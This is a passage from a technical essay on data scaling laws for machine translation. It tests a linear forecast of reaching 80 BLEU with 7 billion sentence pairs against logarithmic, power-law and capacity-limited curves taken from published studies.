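Blin could combine published BLEU scores, even though they were poorly matched, but learned metrics don't share even that common scale. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* scores the same English-German translations with two versions of a learned metric called BLEURT. It also tests a system that generates 1,000 candidate translations of each sentence and keeps the one with the highest expected BLEURT score, using the other candidates as stand-ins for references.

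| Translation | BLEU | BLEURT 0.1 | BLEURT 0.2 | MQM error points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 31.5 | 37.1 | 75.6 | 0.388 |
| Machine, ordinary output | 34.3 | 26.8 | 71.6 | 2.030 |
| Machine, selected with BLEURT 0.1 | 29.2 | 50.0 | 77.1 | 1.571 |
| Machine, selected with BLEURT 0.2 | 25.4 | 43.9 | 79.0 | 1.661 |

The same human translation scores 37.1 on one version of BLEURT and 75.6 on the other, so scores from the two versions cannot be plotted on the same curve. Both versions rank the human above the ordinary machine output, which BLEU does not. But when the system uses BLEURT to select its output, it outscores the human on both versions while still making about four times as many errors as the human. A forecaster with a target of 75.6 would have concluded that the system had reached professional quality, even though no sentence pairs had been added to its training data. *Preliminary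 Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) similarly warns that its automatic ranking might favour systems that select outputs in this way, and says that the human ranking will replace it.

Error points are harder to inflate, but they take a lot of work to collect. Each English-German annotator in the 2021 MQM study worked through about 7,000 segments to cover ten translations. A learning curve would need similar work for every corpus size, preferably by the same people using the same guidelines. WMT has also changed its methods since then. In 2025 it mostly used a simpler protocol in which annotators mark errors and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced a "contrastive" protocol for 2026. A paper cited in *Pterodactyl* (2026) describes contrastive evaluation as judging several translations at once. If the neighbouring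 translations influence a score, results from different years should not be plotted on the same curve.

The target is also a range. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of the data cut the error points by 10%. A system starting at the best machine's 2.02 in the English-German test would need 3.4 doublings, or about 11 times as much data, to reach the third human translation's 1.41. It would need 9.4 doublings, or about 680 times as much data, to reach the best human's 0.75.

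## Does each doubling of the data add the same number of BLEU points?

Studies of how scores grow with data had existed for years when Blin cited a lack of them to defend his straight line. In their 2009 slides, *Learning to Translate*, Turchi, De Bie and Cristianini had already asked how much parallel text a system needs for acceptable translation. They and several other groups found that scores rise by the same number of points with each doubling of the data, rather than with each fixed amount added. This rule fitted the statistical systems of the time well, but it fits the neural systems that replaced them much less well.

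### Phrase-based systems

Before neural networks took over in the mid-2010s, most research systems were phrase-based. A phrase-based system consists mainly of a translation model and a language model. The translation model, built from a parallel corpus, lists short phrases with their possible translations and a probability for each. The language model, built from text in the target language, rates how likely a sequence of words is. To translate a sentence, the software searches for the combination of phrases with the best combined score from the two models.

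*Learning Machine Translation from In-domain and Out-of-domain Data* (Turchi, Goutte and Cristianini, 2012) measured how the BLEU scores of these systems depend on corpus size. The researchers had 18.3 million French-English sentence pairs from the websites of the Canadian government, the European Union and other international bodies, and 5 million Chinese-English pairs from the United Nations. They trained a separate system on each random subset of the data. For French-English, they used 20 subset sizes, with three subsets per size. For Chinese-English, they halved the size repeatedly, down to about 10,000 pairs, with ten subsets per size.

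When they plotted the average scores against the logarithm of corpus size, nearly all the points lay on straight lines. That is logarithmic growth, and it showed no sign of slowing near 18 million pairs. The slope of the line, however, depended heavily on what the system had to translate:

| Training corpus | Test text | BLEU points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English, United Nations | United Nations | 2.1 |
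| Chinese-English, United Nations | Other sources, including news | 0.6 |
| French-English, official websites | Same websites | 1.5 |
| French-English, official websites | European Medicines Agency | 1.1 |
| French-English, official websites | News | 0.6 |

The low figures matter most for Blin's estimate, because DeepL's score comes from a news test. Turchi and colleagues also cite a study by Uszkoreit and colleagues that used much more data. It started from corpora about as large as the French-English one, added more than 4.8 billion words from a different domain, and gained less than 2 points on news. The data grew to roughly eleven times its original size, or 3.5 doublings, so the gain was again below 0.6 points per doubling.

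Large random subsets of the same corpus share most of their sentences, which is a weakness of the method. Two subsets that each contain 95% of the corpus are bound to give similar scores, so the close agreement at the top of the curve is weaker evidence than it seems. The Chinese-English curve is better evidence because it spans nine doublings and most of its subsets are small.

Turchi and colleagues also made a projection, nine years before Blin. Their Chinese-English system did badly on the proceedings of Hong Kong's legislature. They calculated that it would need close to 180 billion more pairs of United Nations text to match, on those proceedings, the score it got on United Nations documents after training on only 10,000 pairs. That is about fifteen doublings, which at 0.6 points each would add nine points.

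### Why the gains were equal

*Learning to Translate* (Turchi, 2012) attributes the equal gains to Zipf's law, the pattern that a few words and phrases are very common and most are very rare. To see how this could work, suppose, as a simplification, that the most common phrase makes up 5% of all text and the phrase at rank r makes up 5%/r. In a corpus of N phrases, the phrase at rank r then occurs about 0.05N/r times, so the corpus contains most phrases up to rank 0.05N, where the expected count is one, and misses many of those beyond it.

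Doubling the corpus moves this limit to rank 0.1N. The phrases between the old and new limits make up about 5% × ln 2, or 3.5%, of all text. This share doesn't depend on N, so going from 1 million to 2 million phrases adds as much coverage as going from 1 billion to 2 billion. If the score rises in proportion to the share of a new text made up of phrases that appear in the training data, each doubling adds the same number of points.

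An earlier study supports the idea that missing phrases were the main problem. Turchi, De Bie and Cristianini (2008), in *Learning Performance of a Machine Translation System*, trained 200 phrase-based systems on random subsets of 1.26 million Spanish-English sentence pairs from the European Parliament. The NIST score, a relative of BLEU that gives more weight to informative word sequences, rose quickly at first and then more slowly, apparently more slowly than a power law.

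They then tested the systems on sentences from their own training data. The score was about 11, compared with 7.5 on new sentences and about 15 for the reference translations scored against themselves. The systems stored phrases of at most seven words and most of the test sentences had more than 20, so they had not simply memorised the answers. A phrase-based system could therefore translate much better when it had stored the right phrases.

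Turchi and colleagues also added random errors to the probabilities in one of the systems. Even errors as large as the probabilities lowered the score by no more than 10%. Most of what the system had learned was evidently in its list of phrases, and their exact probabilities mattered little. They concluded that more data of the same kind was unlikely to help much, and proposed adding linguistic rules or choosing which sentences to have translated.

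### Doubling the monolingual data

A phrase-based system's translation model and language model can learn from different amounts of text, because the language model needs only monolingual data. In *Statistical Machine Translation*, Och (2005) reported that Arabic-English news translation gained 2.5 BLEU points for each doubling of the parallel corpus and 0.5 for each doubling of the news text used for the language model. His chart for the language model runs from 75 million to 18 billion words, or about eight doublings.

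Brants, Och and colleagues extended this work in 2007. Their largest language model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which is comparable to the training data of modern large language models, according to *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023). According to Monz's summary of the results in *Statistical Machine Translation with Local Language Models* (2011), each doubling of news text added about 0.5 BLEU points, and each doubling of general web text added about 0.15. At the lower rate, gaining one BLEU point takes about 100 times as much text.

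Turchi and colleagues found a smaller difference between the two kinds of data. In their French-English tests, doubling the parallel text added about 30% more BLEU points than doubling the language model's text. But for text from the same websites, they estimate that a doubling adds 1.8 points for the parallel data and 1.3 for the language model, so doubling both should add 3.1 points, but they measured a gain of only 1.5. The ratio may still be right, but the sizes of the two gains are doubtful.

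Och used his figures to predict that four times as much data of both kinds would raise the Arabic-English score from 53 to 59. He estimated that human translators would score 63, based on scoring professional translations against one another and adjusting for four references. At 3 points per doubling of both kinds of data, closing that 10-point gap would take 3.3 doublings, or about ten times as much data. That comes to 1.5 billion words of parallel text, far less than Blin's 7 billion sentence pairs, mainly because Och's target was 10 points away and Blin's was 40. But Och already knew in 2005 of test sets on which machines had scored higher than human translators and still translated worse.

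### Neural systems

Turchi wrote in 2012 that the shape of the curve was unlikely to change without major changes in how systems model language and learn. Neural networks were such a change, because they can use what they have learned about one word when they translate a similar one, instead of looking up phrases in a list.

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared the two kinds of system on the same English-Spanish data. Their full corpus had 385.7 million English words, perhaps 15 million sentence pairs. They halved it ten times, trained a neural and a phrase-based system on each portion, and tested them all on news:

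| English words (millions) | Neural BLEU | Gain | Phrase-based BLEU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | – | 16.4 | – |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 18.1 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 11.9 | 4.7 | 19.6 | 1.5 |
| 3.0 | 14.7 | 2.8 | 21.2 | 1.6 |
| 6.0 | 18.2 | 3.5 | 22.2 | 1.0 |
| 12.1 | 22.4 | 4.2 | 23.5 | 1.3 |
| 24.1 | 25.7 | 3.3 | 24.7 | 1.2 |
| 48.2 | 27.4 | 1.7 | 26.1 | 1.4 |
| 96.4 | 29.2 | 1.8 | 26.9 | 0.8 |
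| 192.9 | 30.3 | 1.1 | 27.8 | 0.9 |
| 385.7 | 31.1 | 0.8 | 28.6 | 0.8 |

(Koehn and Knowles give the last phrase-based score as 28.6 in their chart but 28.4 in their text.)

With the least data, the neural system was useless. Given "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama", it produced fluent Spanish about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. With 6 million words, its translation described a Syrian strategy to counter Obama's re-election, and with 12 million it translated the sentence correctly. The neural system overtook the phrase-based system at about 15 million words.

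The neural gains vary widely, starting at 5.6 BLEU points per doubling, staying between about 3 and 4 for a while, and then falling to 0.8. Even the phrase-based gains shrink, from an average of 1.4 over the first five doublings to 1.0 over the last five, although Koehn and Knowles describe a fixed gain per doubling as the established pattern for such systems. That pattern is only an approximation, and its errors add up over ten doublings.

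Some of the unevenness is probably noise, because each score comes from one system rather than an average over several subsets. The curve may also be too steep at the bottom, because Koehn and Knowles mostly used their software's default settings, which may not suit a tiny corpus. It may be too flat at the top, because a larger network might have gained more from the last few doublings.

This curve makes it possible to test Blin's method on a case where the outcome is known. The fifth and sixth scores are 18.2 and 22.4, at 1/64 and 1/32 of the full corpus. A straight line through them rises by 4.2 points for every further 1/64. The remaining 62 of these steps add 260.4 points, for a predicted score of about 283. A logarithmic curve through the same two points adds 4.2 for each of the five remaining doublings and predicts 43.4. The actual score was 31.1. The table repeats the test with later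 pairs of points:

| Portions used for the fit | Straight line | Logarithm | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 and 1/32 | 282.8 | 43.4 | 31.1 |
| 1/16 and 1/8 | 51.2 | 32.5 | 31.1 |
| 1/8 and 1/4 | 40.0 | 32.8 | 31.1 |
| 1/4 and 1/2 | 32.5 | 31.4 | 31.1 |

The fit to 1/8 and 1/4 most resembles Blin's calculation. It also uses two corpora, one twice the size of the other, and it extends the line to four times the larger corpus, where Blin extended his to 3.5 times. The line predicts a further gain of 10.8 points, but the system gained 1.9. The logarithm predicts a gain of 3.6, which is much closer but still almost twice the actual gain.

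### What the added data contains

All these curves apply when the new sentences resemble the old ones. Developers can also choose which sentences to add, and a good choice can raise the score faster than the curve. Bloodgood and Callison-Burch (2010), in *Bucking the Trend*, simulated this with an Urdu-English corpus of about 88,000 sentence pairs. They kept adding sentences that contained common phrases missing from the data so far, and stopped when none were missing. The resulting system used 22% fewer words than the full corpus and scored 21.92 BLEU, compared with 21.87 for the full corpus.

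They then paid online workers one cent per phrase to translate 20,580 Urdu phrases that were missing from the whole corpus. This added only about 3% to the data, but the score rose about ten times as fast as before. This is what one would expect if missing phrases were holding these systems back.

Adding bad data can lower the BLEU score, especially for neural systems. In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) added an equal amount of unfiltered web text to a clean German-English corpus. The phrase-based score rose from 24.0 to 25.2, a normal gain for a doubling. But the neural score fell from 27.2 to 17.3, so the number of sentence pairs alone does not show whether a doubling will help.

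### The seven-billion estimate with logarithmic growth

Blin's two points are at 1 and 2 billion pairs, exactly one doubling apart. His gain of 8 points per billion is therefore also a gain of 8 points per doubling, and it takes only one change to his calculation to make the growth logarithmic. If each doubling adds g points, the score reaches 80 at

D = 2 × 2^((80 − 40)/g) billion pairs.

With g = 8 that means five doublings, to 4, 8, 16, 32 and finally 64 billion. The same inputs that gave 7 billion on a straight line now give nine times as much. The measured gains are all much smaller than 8, and they lead to far larger numbers:

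| Points per doubling | Origin | Doublings | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Blin's two points | 5 | 64 billion |
| 2.1 | Phrase-based, United Nations text | 19 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 1.5 | Phrase-based, official websites | 27 | 2.1 × 10^17 |
| 0.8 | Neural, last measured doubling | 50 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| 0.6 | Phrase-based, news | 67 | 2.3 × 10^29 |

Blin's imaginary reader, who needs 570 years for a billion pairs, would need about 600 million years for the second row.

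A gain of 8 points per doubling is not credible at these sizes. If each doubling added 8 points, a system that scores 40 with 2 billion pairs would score zero with 62.5 million, but the German-English system from the 2018 back-translation study scored 28.3 with 5.2 million. A logarithmic curve through that score and Google's 40 rises by about 1.4 points per doubling. This figure is rough because the two scores come from different test sets, but it is close to what Turchi and colleagues measured for French.

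The other rows are not forecasts either. The largest corpora behind these measured gains have 15 to 18 million pairs, and Blin's starting point is more than 100 times larger. Blin was right insofar as these studies did not measure growth at the sizes he asked about, but they did give him good reason to reject a straight line.

The choice of target also matters far more if BLEU grows with the logarithm of the data. On Blin's line, each extra point requires 125 million more pairs. At 2.1 points per doubling, each extra point multiplies the required total by 1.4. A target of 44.8, the score of professional translators from English into French, would take about 10 billion pairs. Metaculus's target of 50 would take 54 billion, and Blin's target of 80 would take about 20,000 times as many as Metaculus's.

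### Where logarithmic growth ends

BLEU cannot exceed 100, so it cannot keep rising logarithmically as the data grows. At 8 points per doubling, Blin's score would pass 100 at about 360 billion pairs, and at 2.1 points per doubling, at about 8 × 10^17. The explanation from Zipf's law also implies a limit, because if each doubling covers another 3.5% of all text, the equal gains must stop once coverage reaches 100%.

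Turchi and colleagues dismissed the limit set by BLEU's maximum score of 100 as having little practical relevance, because developers would run out of data long before reaching even half of that score. That was reasonable for their own systems. But the neural gains that Koehn and Knowles measured were already shrinking at scores between 25 and 31. A system can stop improving on BLEU well below the maximum, since even a professional's translation matches only part of the reference.

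From 24 million words onwards, the neural gains were 3.3, 1.7, 1.8, 1.1 and 0.8, shrinking by an average of about 30% per doubling. The formula with a ceiling, y = c − aD^(−p), predicts gains that shrink by a constant proportion. If they kept shrinking at that rate, all future doublings together would add 0.8 × 0.7/(1 − 0.7), or about 1.9 points, and the score would never exceed 33. No amount of similar data would then bring that system to 80, so the answer to Blin's question would be neither 7 billion nor 10^15. However, five noisy gains from one experiment are too few to establish a ceiling, and a larger network might raise it. Kolachina and colleagues fitted curves with a ceiling to phrase-based systems in 2012, and later studies of neural systems fitted power laws to loss instead of BLEU.

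## Do neural systems follow a power law or level off?

Neural systems do both, depending on whether network size is held fixed and which metric is used. A network of fixed size gains less and less from additional sentence pairs until it almost stops improving, while a series of ever larger networks can follow a power law for much longer. BLEU can also level off while loss is still falling steadily. Blin extended his line to 7 billion pairs without saying how large the network would be, although the result depends heavily on its size.

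### Fixed and growing networks

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, tested both cases on 4.5 million German-English sentence pairs. They shuffled the corpus, drew subsets each about twice as large as the last, and trained networks on every subset. They measured the error rate, the share of reference tokens that the network's top prediction missed, rather than BLEU or loss.

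The first experiments kept the network's size fixed, measured by its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. With 17 million parameters, the error followed a power law with a floor and an exponent of 0.36, so each doubling of the data cut the part above the floor by 22%. With 48 million parameters, the exponent was 0.30 and each doubling cut that part by 19%. The floor comes at least partly from the network's limited capacity to store what it could learn from more sentences.

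With the best network size chosen for each subset of the data, the error curve followed a pure power law over a longer range, with an exponent of about 0.128. The smaller exponent doesn't mean the larger networks learned worse, because it applies to the whole error, while the steeper exponents for the fixed networks apply only to the error above a floor those networks could never get below. Progress is still slow, since each doubling of the data cuts the error by 8.5%, and halving the error takes about 225 times as much data.

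Even on this curve, the error for the largest training subsets lay above the power law. Hestness and colleagues blamed this partly on the difficulty of training larger networks and expected a wider search for good settings to bring the error closer to the power law. They also expected real tasks to have an error floor that no network can get below, for example because some training examples are wrong, but they did not reach it in translation or in the three other fields they studied. Blin extended his line from 2 billion pairs, more than 400 times as many as their corpus held, so the floor could easily lie between those two sizes.

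### One formula for data and network size

Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021), in *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, described both effects with a single formula. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most current translation systems, with between 393,000 and 56 million parameters. The corpora were random subsets of three larger ones, starting at about 40,000 pairs. If N is the number of parameters and D the amount of data, the loss was close to

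L = [(N_C/N)^(q/p) + D_C/D]^p

where N_C, D_C, p and q are constants fitted separately for each language pair. The first term in the brackets shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. If the network is so large that the first term hardly matters, the formula becomes L = (D_C/D)^p, a pure power law. If the network stays the same size and only the data grows, the loss levels off at (N_C/N)^q.

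| Translation into English from | Full corpus (million pairs) | p | Loss cut per doubling of data | q | Loss cut per doubling of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 51.1 | 0.38 | 23% | 0.11 | 7% |
| German | 28.3 | 0.35 | 22% | 0.13 | 9% |
| Chinese | 35.9 | 0.43 | 26% | 0.12 | 8% |

Each cut in the table assumes the other quantity is unlimited. In practice both terms matter, and to halve them together, a developer must make the network 2^(p/q) times larger for each doubling of the data. That is 6.5 times for German and about 12 times for Chinese.

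The exponents changed little when Gordon and colleagues fitted them to only 3 to 6% of the data. The largest difference was 0.026, for Russian. In a forecast for 32 times as much data, an exponent error of that size would put the loss off by about 9%.

Very small corpora did not follow the power law. With fewer than about 40,000 pairs, the loss stayed at 7.8, close to the 7 that a model gets by predicting from token frequencies alone. Reducing the vocabulary from 30,000 tokens to 2,000 restored the power law. Including the points that stayed near 7.8 in a fit would therefore give the wrong slope for larger corpora.

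The formula must also fail when N and D are very large. As both grow without limit, it gives a loss that approaches zero, which is impossible because translators can word the same sentence in different ways.

### Why BLEU levels off anyway

Gordon and colleagues also compared each system's loss with its BLEU score. For a given language pair and vocabulary, they found that BLEU rose exponentially as the loss fell:

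BLEU = B × e^(−kL)

B and k are again fitted constants. For a network large enough that data is the only limit, L can be replaced by (D_C/D)^p, which gives

BLEU = B × exp(−k × (D_C/D)^p)

(In the paper's version of this formula the minus sign is missing, which would make BLEU fall as the data grows.)

As D grows, (D_C/D)^p approaches zero, the exponential approaches 1, and BLEU approaches B. Each doubling of D cuts the loss by the same proportion, but the cuts get smaller in absolute terms, and the change in BLEU depends on the absolute change in loss.

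For example, the first doubling of data for the invented system from the first section raised BLEU from 20 to 22 and cut the loss from 3.0 to 2.7. The exponential formula fits both points if k is 0.318 and B is 51.9. In the table, the loss follows a power law with no floor.

| Doublings of the data | Loss | BLEU from the loss | BLEU with logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 20.0 | 20 |
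| 1 | 2.70 | 22.0 | 22 |
| 2 | 2.43 | 24.0 | 24 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 37.2 | 40 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 46.2 | 60 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 51.1 | 100 |

The two BLEU columns are almost identical for the first few doublings. The formula's gain per doubling is largest when kL = 1, where BLEU is B/e, or 37% of its ceiling, and the gain changes slowly near that point. A researcher who measured a few doublings there would find nearly equal gains and might conclude that BLEU grows logarithmically. The gain falls to 1.4 points by the tenth doubling and 0.6 by the twentieth.

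The formula also suits Koehn and Knowles's neural system, whose score rose from 30.3 to 31.1 with the last doubling of training data. With p between 0.35 and 0.43, a curve through these two scores levels off at about 34. The shrinking gains in the same experiment suggested a limit of 33, but both estimates depend on small differences between noisy scores.

B is only as accurate as the fit used to estimate it. B is the score at zero loss, which no system can reach, so the true ceiling for a given test set should be lower.

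Gordon and colleagues used their formula to estimate the cost of raising a BLEU score. For Tagalog and Swahili, which had fewer than 50,000 sentence pairs each, they predicted that spending $60,000 on translation would roughly double either corpus and add 10 to 15 BLEU points. They assumed that translators charge 10 cents a word, or about one cent per byte of data. The predicted gain is far larger than the 5.6 points that Koehn and Knowles's system actually gained from its first doubling, and Gordon and colleagues warn that the link between loss and BLEU becomes noisy below 15 BLEU. Data also helps most when a corpus is this small, so their price per point is little help in estimating the cost of improving a system that already has billions of pairs.

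### Data-limited and capacity-limited systems

Two studies at Google used amounts of data much closer to those in Blin's estimate. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021) trained English-German and German-English transformers on about 2.2 billion sentence pairs and varied only the size of the network, up to about 3 billion parameters. The loss followed a power law with a floor, which represents the part of the reference translation that nobody could predict. The encoder and decoder had separate exponents, and enlarging the decoder lowered the loss more than enlarging the encoder.

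Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, varied the data as well. They trained networks of 170 million to 800 million parameters on English-German corpora of 500,000 to 512 million pairs. For a network of fixed size, they found

L = a × (1/D + C)^p

where D is in millions of pairs and C reflects the limits of the network. This is Gordon and colleagues' formula with the network term held constant, tested on ten times as much data.

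The behaviour depends on which of the two terms in the brackets is larger. When 1/D is much larger than C, the system is data-limited. The loss then falls roughly as D^(−p), and a larger network hardly helps. When C is much larger than 1/D, the system is capacity-limited. The formula is then close to

L = aC^p × (1 + p/(CD))

so the loss approaches a floor of aC^p, and the part above the floor is proportional to 1/D. The change from one regime to the other is gradual and centres on CD = 1.

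For an encoder-decoder transformer with about 300 million parameters, Bansal and colleagues fitted a = 1.969, C = 0.057 and p = 0.285. The change from a power law to levelling off therefore comes at 1/0.057, or about 17.5 million pairs. Blin's starting point of 2 billion is more than 100 times that number. The table gives the loss from this formula for this network and for a hypothetical larger one with half the value of C.

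| Sentence pairs | Loss (C = 0.057) | Loss with C halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.0004 | 1.9848 |
| 16 million | 1.0747 | 0.9944 |
| 512 million | 0.8787 | 0.7279 |
| 1 billion | 0.8746 | 0.7213 |
| 2 billion | 0.8725 | 0.7178 |
| 7 billion | 0.8709 | 0.7153 |
| No limit | 0.8703 | 0.7143 |

The second billion sentence pairs lower the loss by 0.0022. The next five billion lower it by only 0.0015, and unlimited data beyond that would lower it by another 0.0006. These differences are too small to measure by comparing a single pair of systems. When Ghorbani and colleagues repeated training with different random starting values, they estimated that chance alone moved the loss by about 0.003.

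A larger network has a lower C. At 2 billion pairs, halving C lowers the loss by 0.155, about 100 times as much as adding five billion pairs, but at 1 million pairs it lowers the loss by only 0.016. A larger network also stays data-limited up to a larger dataset, since halving C moves the change of regime from 17.5 million to 35 million pairs. But C can't be reduced to zero, because in the version of the law that covers both data and network size, which Bansal and colleagues calculate from Ghorbani and colleagues' results, C includes a floor that remains even for a network of unlimited size.

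C also depends on the type of network. A decoder-only transformer (the design used for most large language models) with about as many parameters as the encoder-decoder had a C of 0.11. Its value of a was lower, at 1.817, so by the fitted formula it has a lower loss with 1 million pairs, 1.87 against 2.00. But its loss levels off sooner and at a higher value, 0.97 against 0.87. A developer who compared the two on a small corpus could therefore choose the wrong one for a large corpus. The exponent was about the same for both networks. It also stayed close to 0.28 when Bansal and colleagues used noisier data, but not when they used back-translated text.

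All figures above 512 million pairs are extrapolations beyond the data used to fit the formula, but their direction is well supported. When Bansal and colleagues fitted a separate curve to the points from 32 million pairs upwards, the part of the loss above the floor fell roughly in proportion to 1/D for the smaller networks, as the formula requires. The larger networks had not yet reached that stage.

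### Three formulas for BLEU and loss

Converting these losses into BLEU scores requires knowing how the two are related, and the studies seem to disagree on this. Gordon and colleagues found an exponential relationship, while Bansal and colleagues found a nearly linear one. Ghorbani and colleagues found a power law, BLEU = cL^(−s), for their better systems.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a short piece of any of these curves is almost straight. Suppose that a system scores 25 BLEU at a loss of 1.2 and 35 at a loss of 0.9. All three formulas can pass through both points:

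| Relationship | BLEU at a loss of 1.05 | At 0.6 | At 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 30.0 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Exponential | 29.6 | 49.0 | 68.6 |
| Power law | 29.2 | 56.2 | 126.5 |

Between the two measured points, the formulas differ by less than one BLEU point, less than the effect of a change in tokenisation. The curvature is obvious over a wider range, such as 5 to 35, where the exponential would give 13 at the midpoint and the straight line would give 20. Gordon and colleagues included tiny networks and corpora of 40,000 pairs, so they had many poor systems. Bansal and colleagues started with 500,000 pairs and networks at least three times as large as Gordon's largest. That probably explains why Gordon's group saw a curve and Bansal's saw a line. Both formulas can be right for the systems they cover, but a forecast of 80 BLEU from systems that score 35 depends almost entirely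 on which one the forecaster picks.

Lower loss does not always bring higher BLEU. Ghorbani and colleagues found that larger networks had both lower loss and higher BLEU on test sentences first written in the target language. On test sentences that translators had produced from a source text, loss kept falling as the networks grew, but BLEU got worse beyond a certain point. BLEURT, a learned metric, showed the same pattern, so BLEU's penalty for paraphrase is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

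Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, found another exception. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model first on monolingual text and then on sentence pairs. For English to French, adding English-only text at the first stage kept lowering the translation loss, but BLEU eventually fell if the set of sentence pairs was small. With text in both languages, BLEU rose steadily and fitted a formula with no ceiling, based on the logarithm of the amount of text. With the full set of sentence pairs, the extra text made little or no difference to BLEU. These results don't contradict the curves for sentence pairs, because they measure the effect of adding monolingual text.

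### Newer studies

Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of the loss curves, but it has not produced a dependable formula for translation quality. Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task*, trained six models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters on 471 million sentence pairs in eight European languages. The loss fitted a formula with a floor, a term for network size and a term for data:

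L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

The formula described all six models well when it was fitted to all of them, but it predicted the larger models badly when it was fitted to only some of the smaller ones. Curves fitted to one language direction also did not fit another. D in the formula is the number of examples processed so far in a single training run, which went through the corpus about seven times, so the data term describes progress during training and not the effect of a larger corpus.

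The gains in their BLEU scores also shrink as the networks get larger. On general text, the average rose from 29.6 to 32.4 between 70 million and 160 million parameters, or about 2.3 points per doubling. Between 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, it rose from 34.4 to 36.1, or about 0.6 points per doubling.

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman provide the closest check on Bansal and colleagues' exponent in *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025). They trained a 133-million-parameter model on 500,000, 1 million and 2 million English-German pairs from ParaCrawl, and found a power law with a floor and an exponent of 0.25 or 0.26. Bansal and colleagues found a slightly higher exponent, 0.285, and estimate that chance variation in training can shift an exponent by about 0.02. The floor is much less certain, since two fitting methods applied to the same experiments gave 0.147 and 0.067. The experiments used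 only three corpus sizes, all in the range where data is the main limit, so they give little information about where the curve levels off.

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025) reports 774 training experiments on multilingual language models with up to 8 billion parameters. It measured how well the models predict ordinary text, not translations. Its formula also has a floor, and the curves for six languages, from English to Swahili, were nearly parallel, so extra data and larger networks helped all six at a similar rate. The formula replaces D with an effective amount of data, in which text in other languages counts for a fraction and repeated text counts for less each time. However often U tokens of unique text are repeated, they can never be worth more than U × (1 + 1/λ) tokens, where λ is a fitted constant. If translation has a similar limit, a developer could not get to 7 billion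 pairs by reusing 2 billion.

Speech translation gives an example of a network that is too small. In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate recorded speech into text in another language. With the network fixed at 1 billion parameters, more training data raised BLEU for most language pairs but lowered it considerably from English into German. They suspect that the network had run out of capacity. Increasing it to 9 billion parameters, with the data unchanged, raised the English-German score from 16.6 to 28.9. But no increase in size did much for Japanese into English, apparently because they had only one hour of recordings for that pair.

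In the most recent of these studies, *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation*, Shang, Gao and colleagues (2026) started from Google's open, general-purpose Gemma 3 language models. They first trained the models further on 100 million to 3 billion tokens in each of 46 languages, using parallel text and then monolingual text where that ran out. The second stage of training used a small set of high-quality sentence pairs. More text at the first stage improved the translations at every model size, with diminishing returns. At the second stage, about 100,000 pairs across all the languages were enough for the largest models.

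Shang and colleagues' result seems to conflict in one respect with Bansal and colleagues' law. Under that law, a larger network should make better use of extra data, but the gains shrank most for the larger Gemma models. However, those models already translated well before the extra training, and the flattening appeared mainly in COMET, a learned metric on which the best systems all score around 90 out of 100. Shang and colleagues did not fit a formula, so their results support diminishing returns in general rather than a particular curve.

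### The seven-billion estimate with a power law

Blin's calculation can be repeated with each of these shapes. His figures imply a score of 32 at 1 billion pairs and 40 at 2 billion. For networks that grow with the data, Gordon and colleagues' formula for BLEU can be fitted to both scores, with p taken from one of their three language pairs. For a fixed network, BLEU is assumed to rise in proportion to the fall in loss or error. Hestness and colleagues' form then gives a score of c − aD^(−0.3), where D is the number of pairs in billions. In Bansal and colleagues' law, the part of the loss above the floor is proportional to 1/D at these sizes, so the score is close to 48 − 16/D.

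| Growth beyond 2 billion pairs | Score at 7 billion | Ceiling | Pairs needed for 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (Blin) | 80 | none | 7 billion |
| Logarithmic | 54.5 | none | 64 billion |
| Growing network, p = 0.35 (German) | 53.4 | 90 | 480 billion |
| Growing network, p = 0.38 (Russian) | 53.0 | 84 | 2.8 trillion |
| Growing network, p = 0.43 (Chinese) | 52.3 | 76 | never |
| Fixed network, Hestness and colleagues | 50.8 | 75 | never |
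| Fixed network, Bansal and colleagues | 45.7 | 48 | never |

All the curves except the straight line give a score between 45 and 55 at 7 billion pairs. Their estimates of the amount needed to reach 80 vary far more. For the growing networks, the curve reaches 80 at 480 billion pairs with an exponent of 0.35 but never reaches it with an exponent of 0.43, even though all three exponents come from the same study and are based on corpora of at most 51 million pairs.

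The last row follows from the shape of the 1/D curve. Each doubling of the data halves the distance to the ceiling, so all the data after the second billion adds only as much as the second billion did. If the second billion added 8 points, the rest can add 8 more, which puts the ceiling at 48. If the link between loss and BLEU is exponential rather than linear, the ceiling is 50.

All these rows are based on Blin's gain of 8 points, but that gain is incompatible with Bansal and colleagues' law for a fixed network. In their encoder-decoder fit, the loss falls by 1.13 between 1 million and 1 billion pairs. Even if that whole fall corresponded to 40 BLEU points, the second billion pairs would add less than a tenth of a point, and the next five billion would add even less. A gain of 8 points would have to come from something else, such as a larger network, cleaner data or an easier test set.

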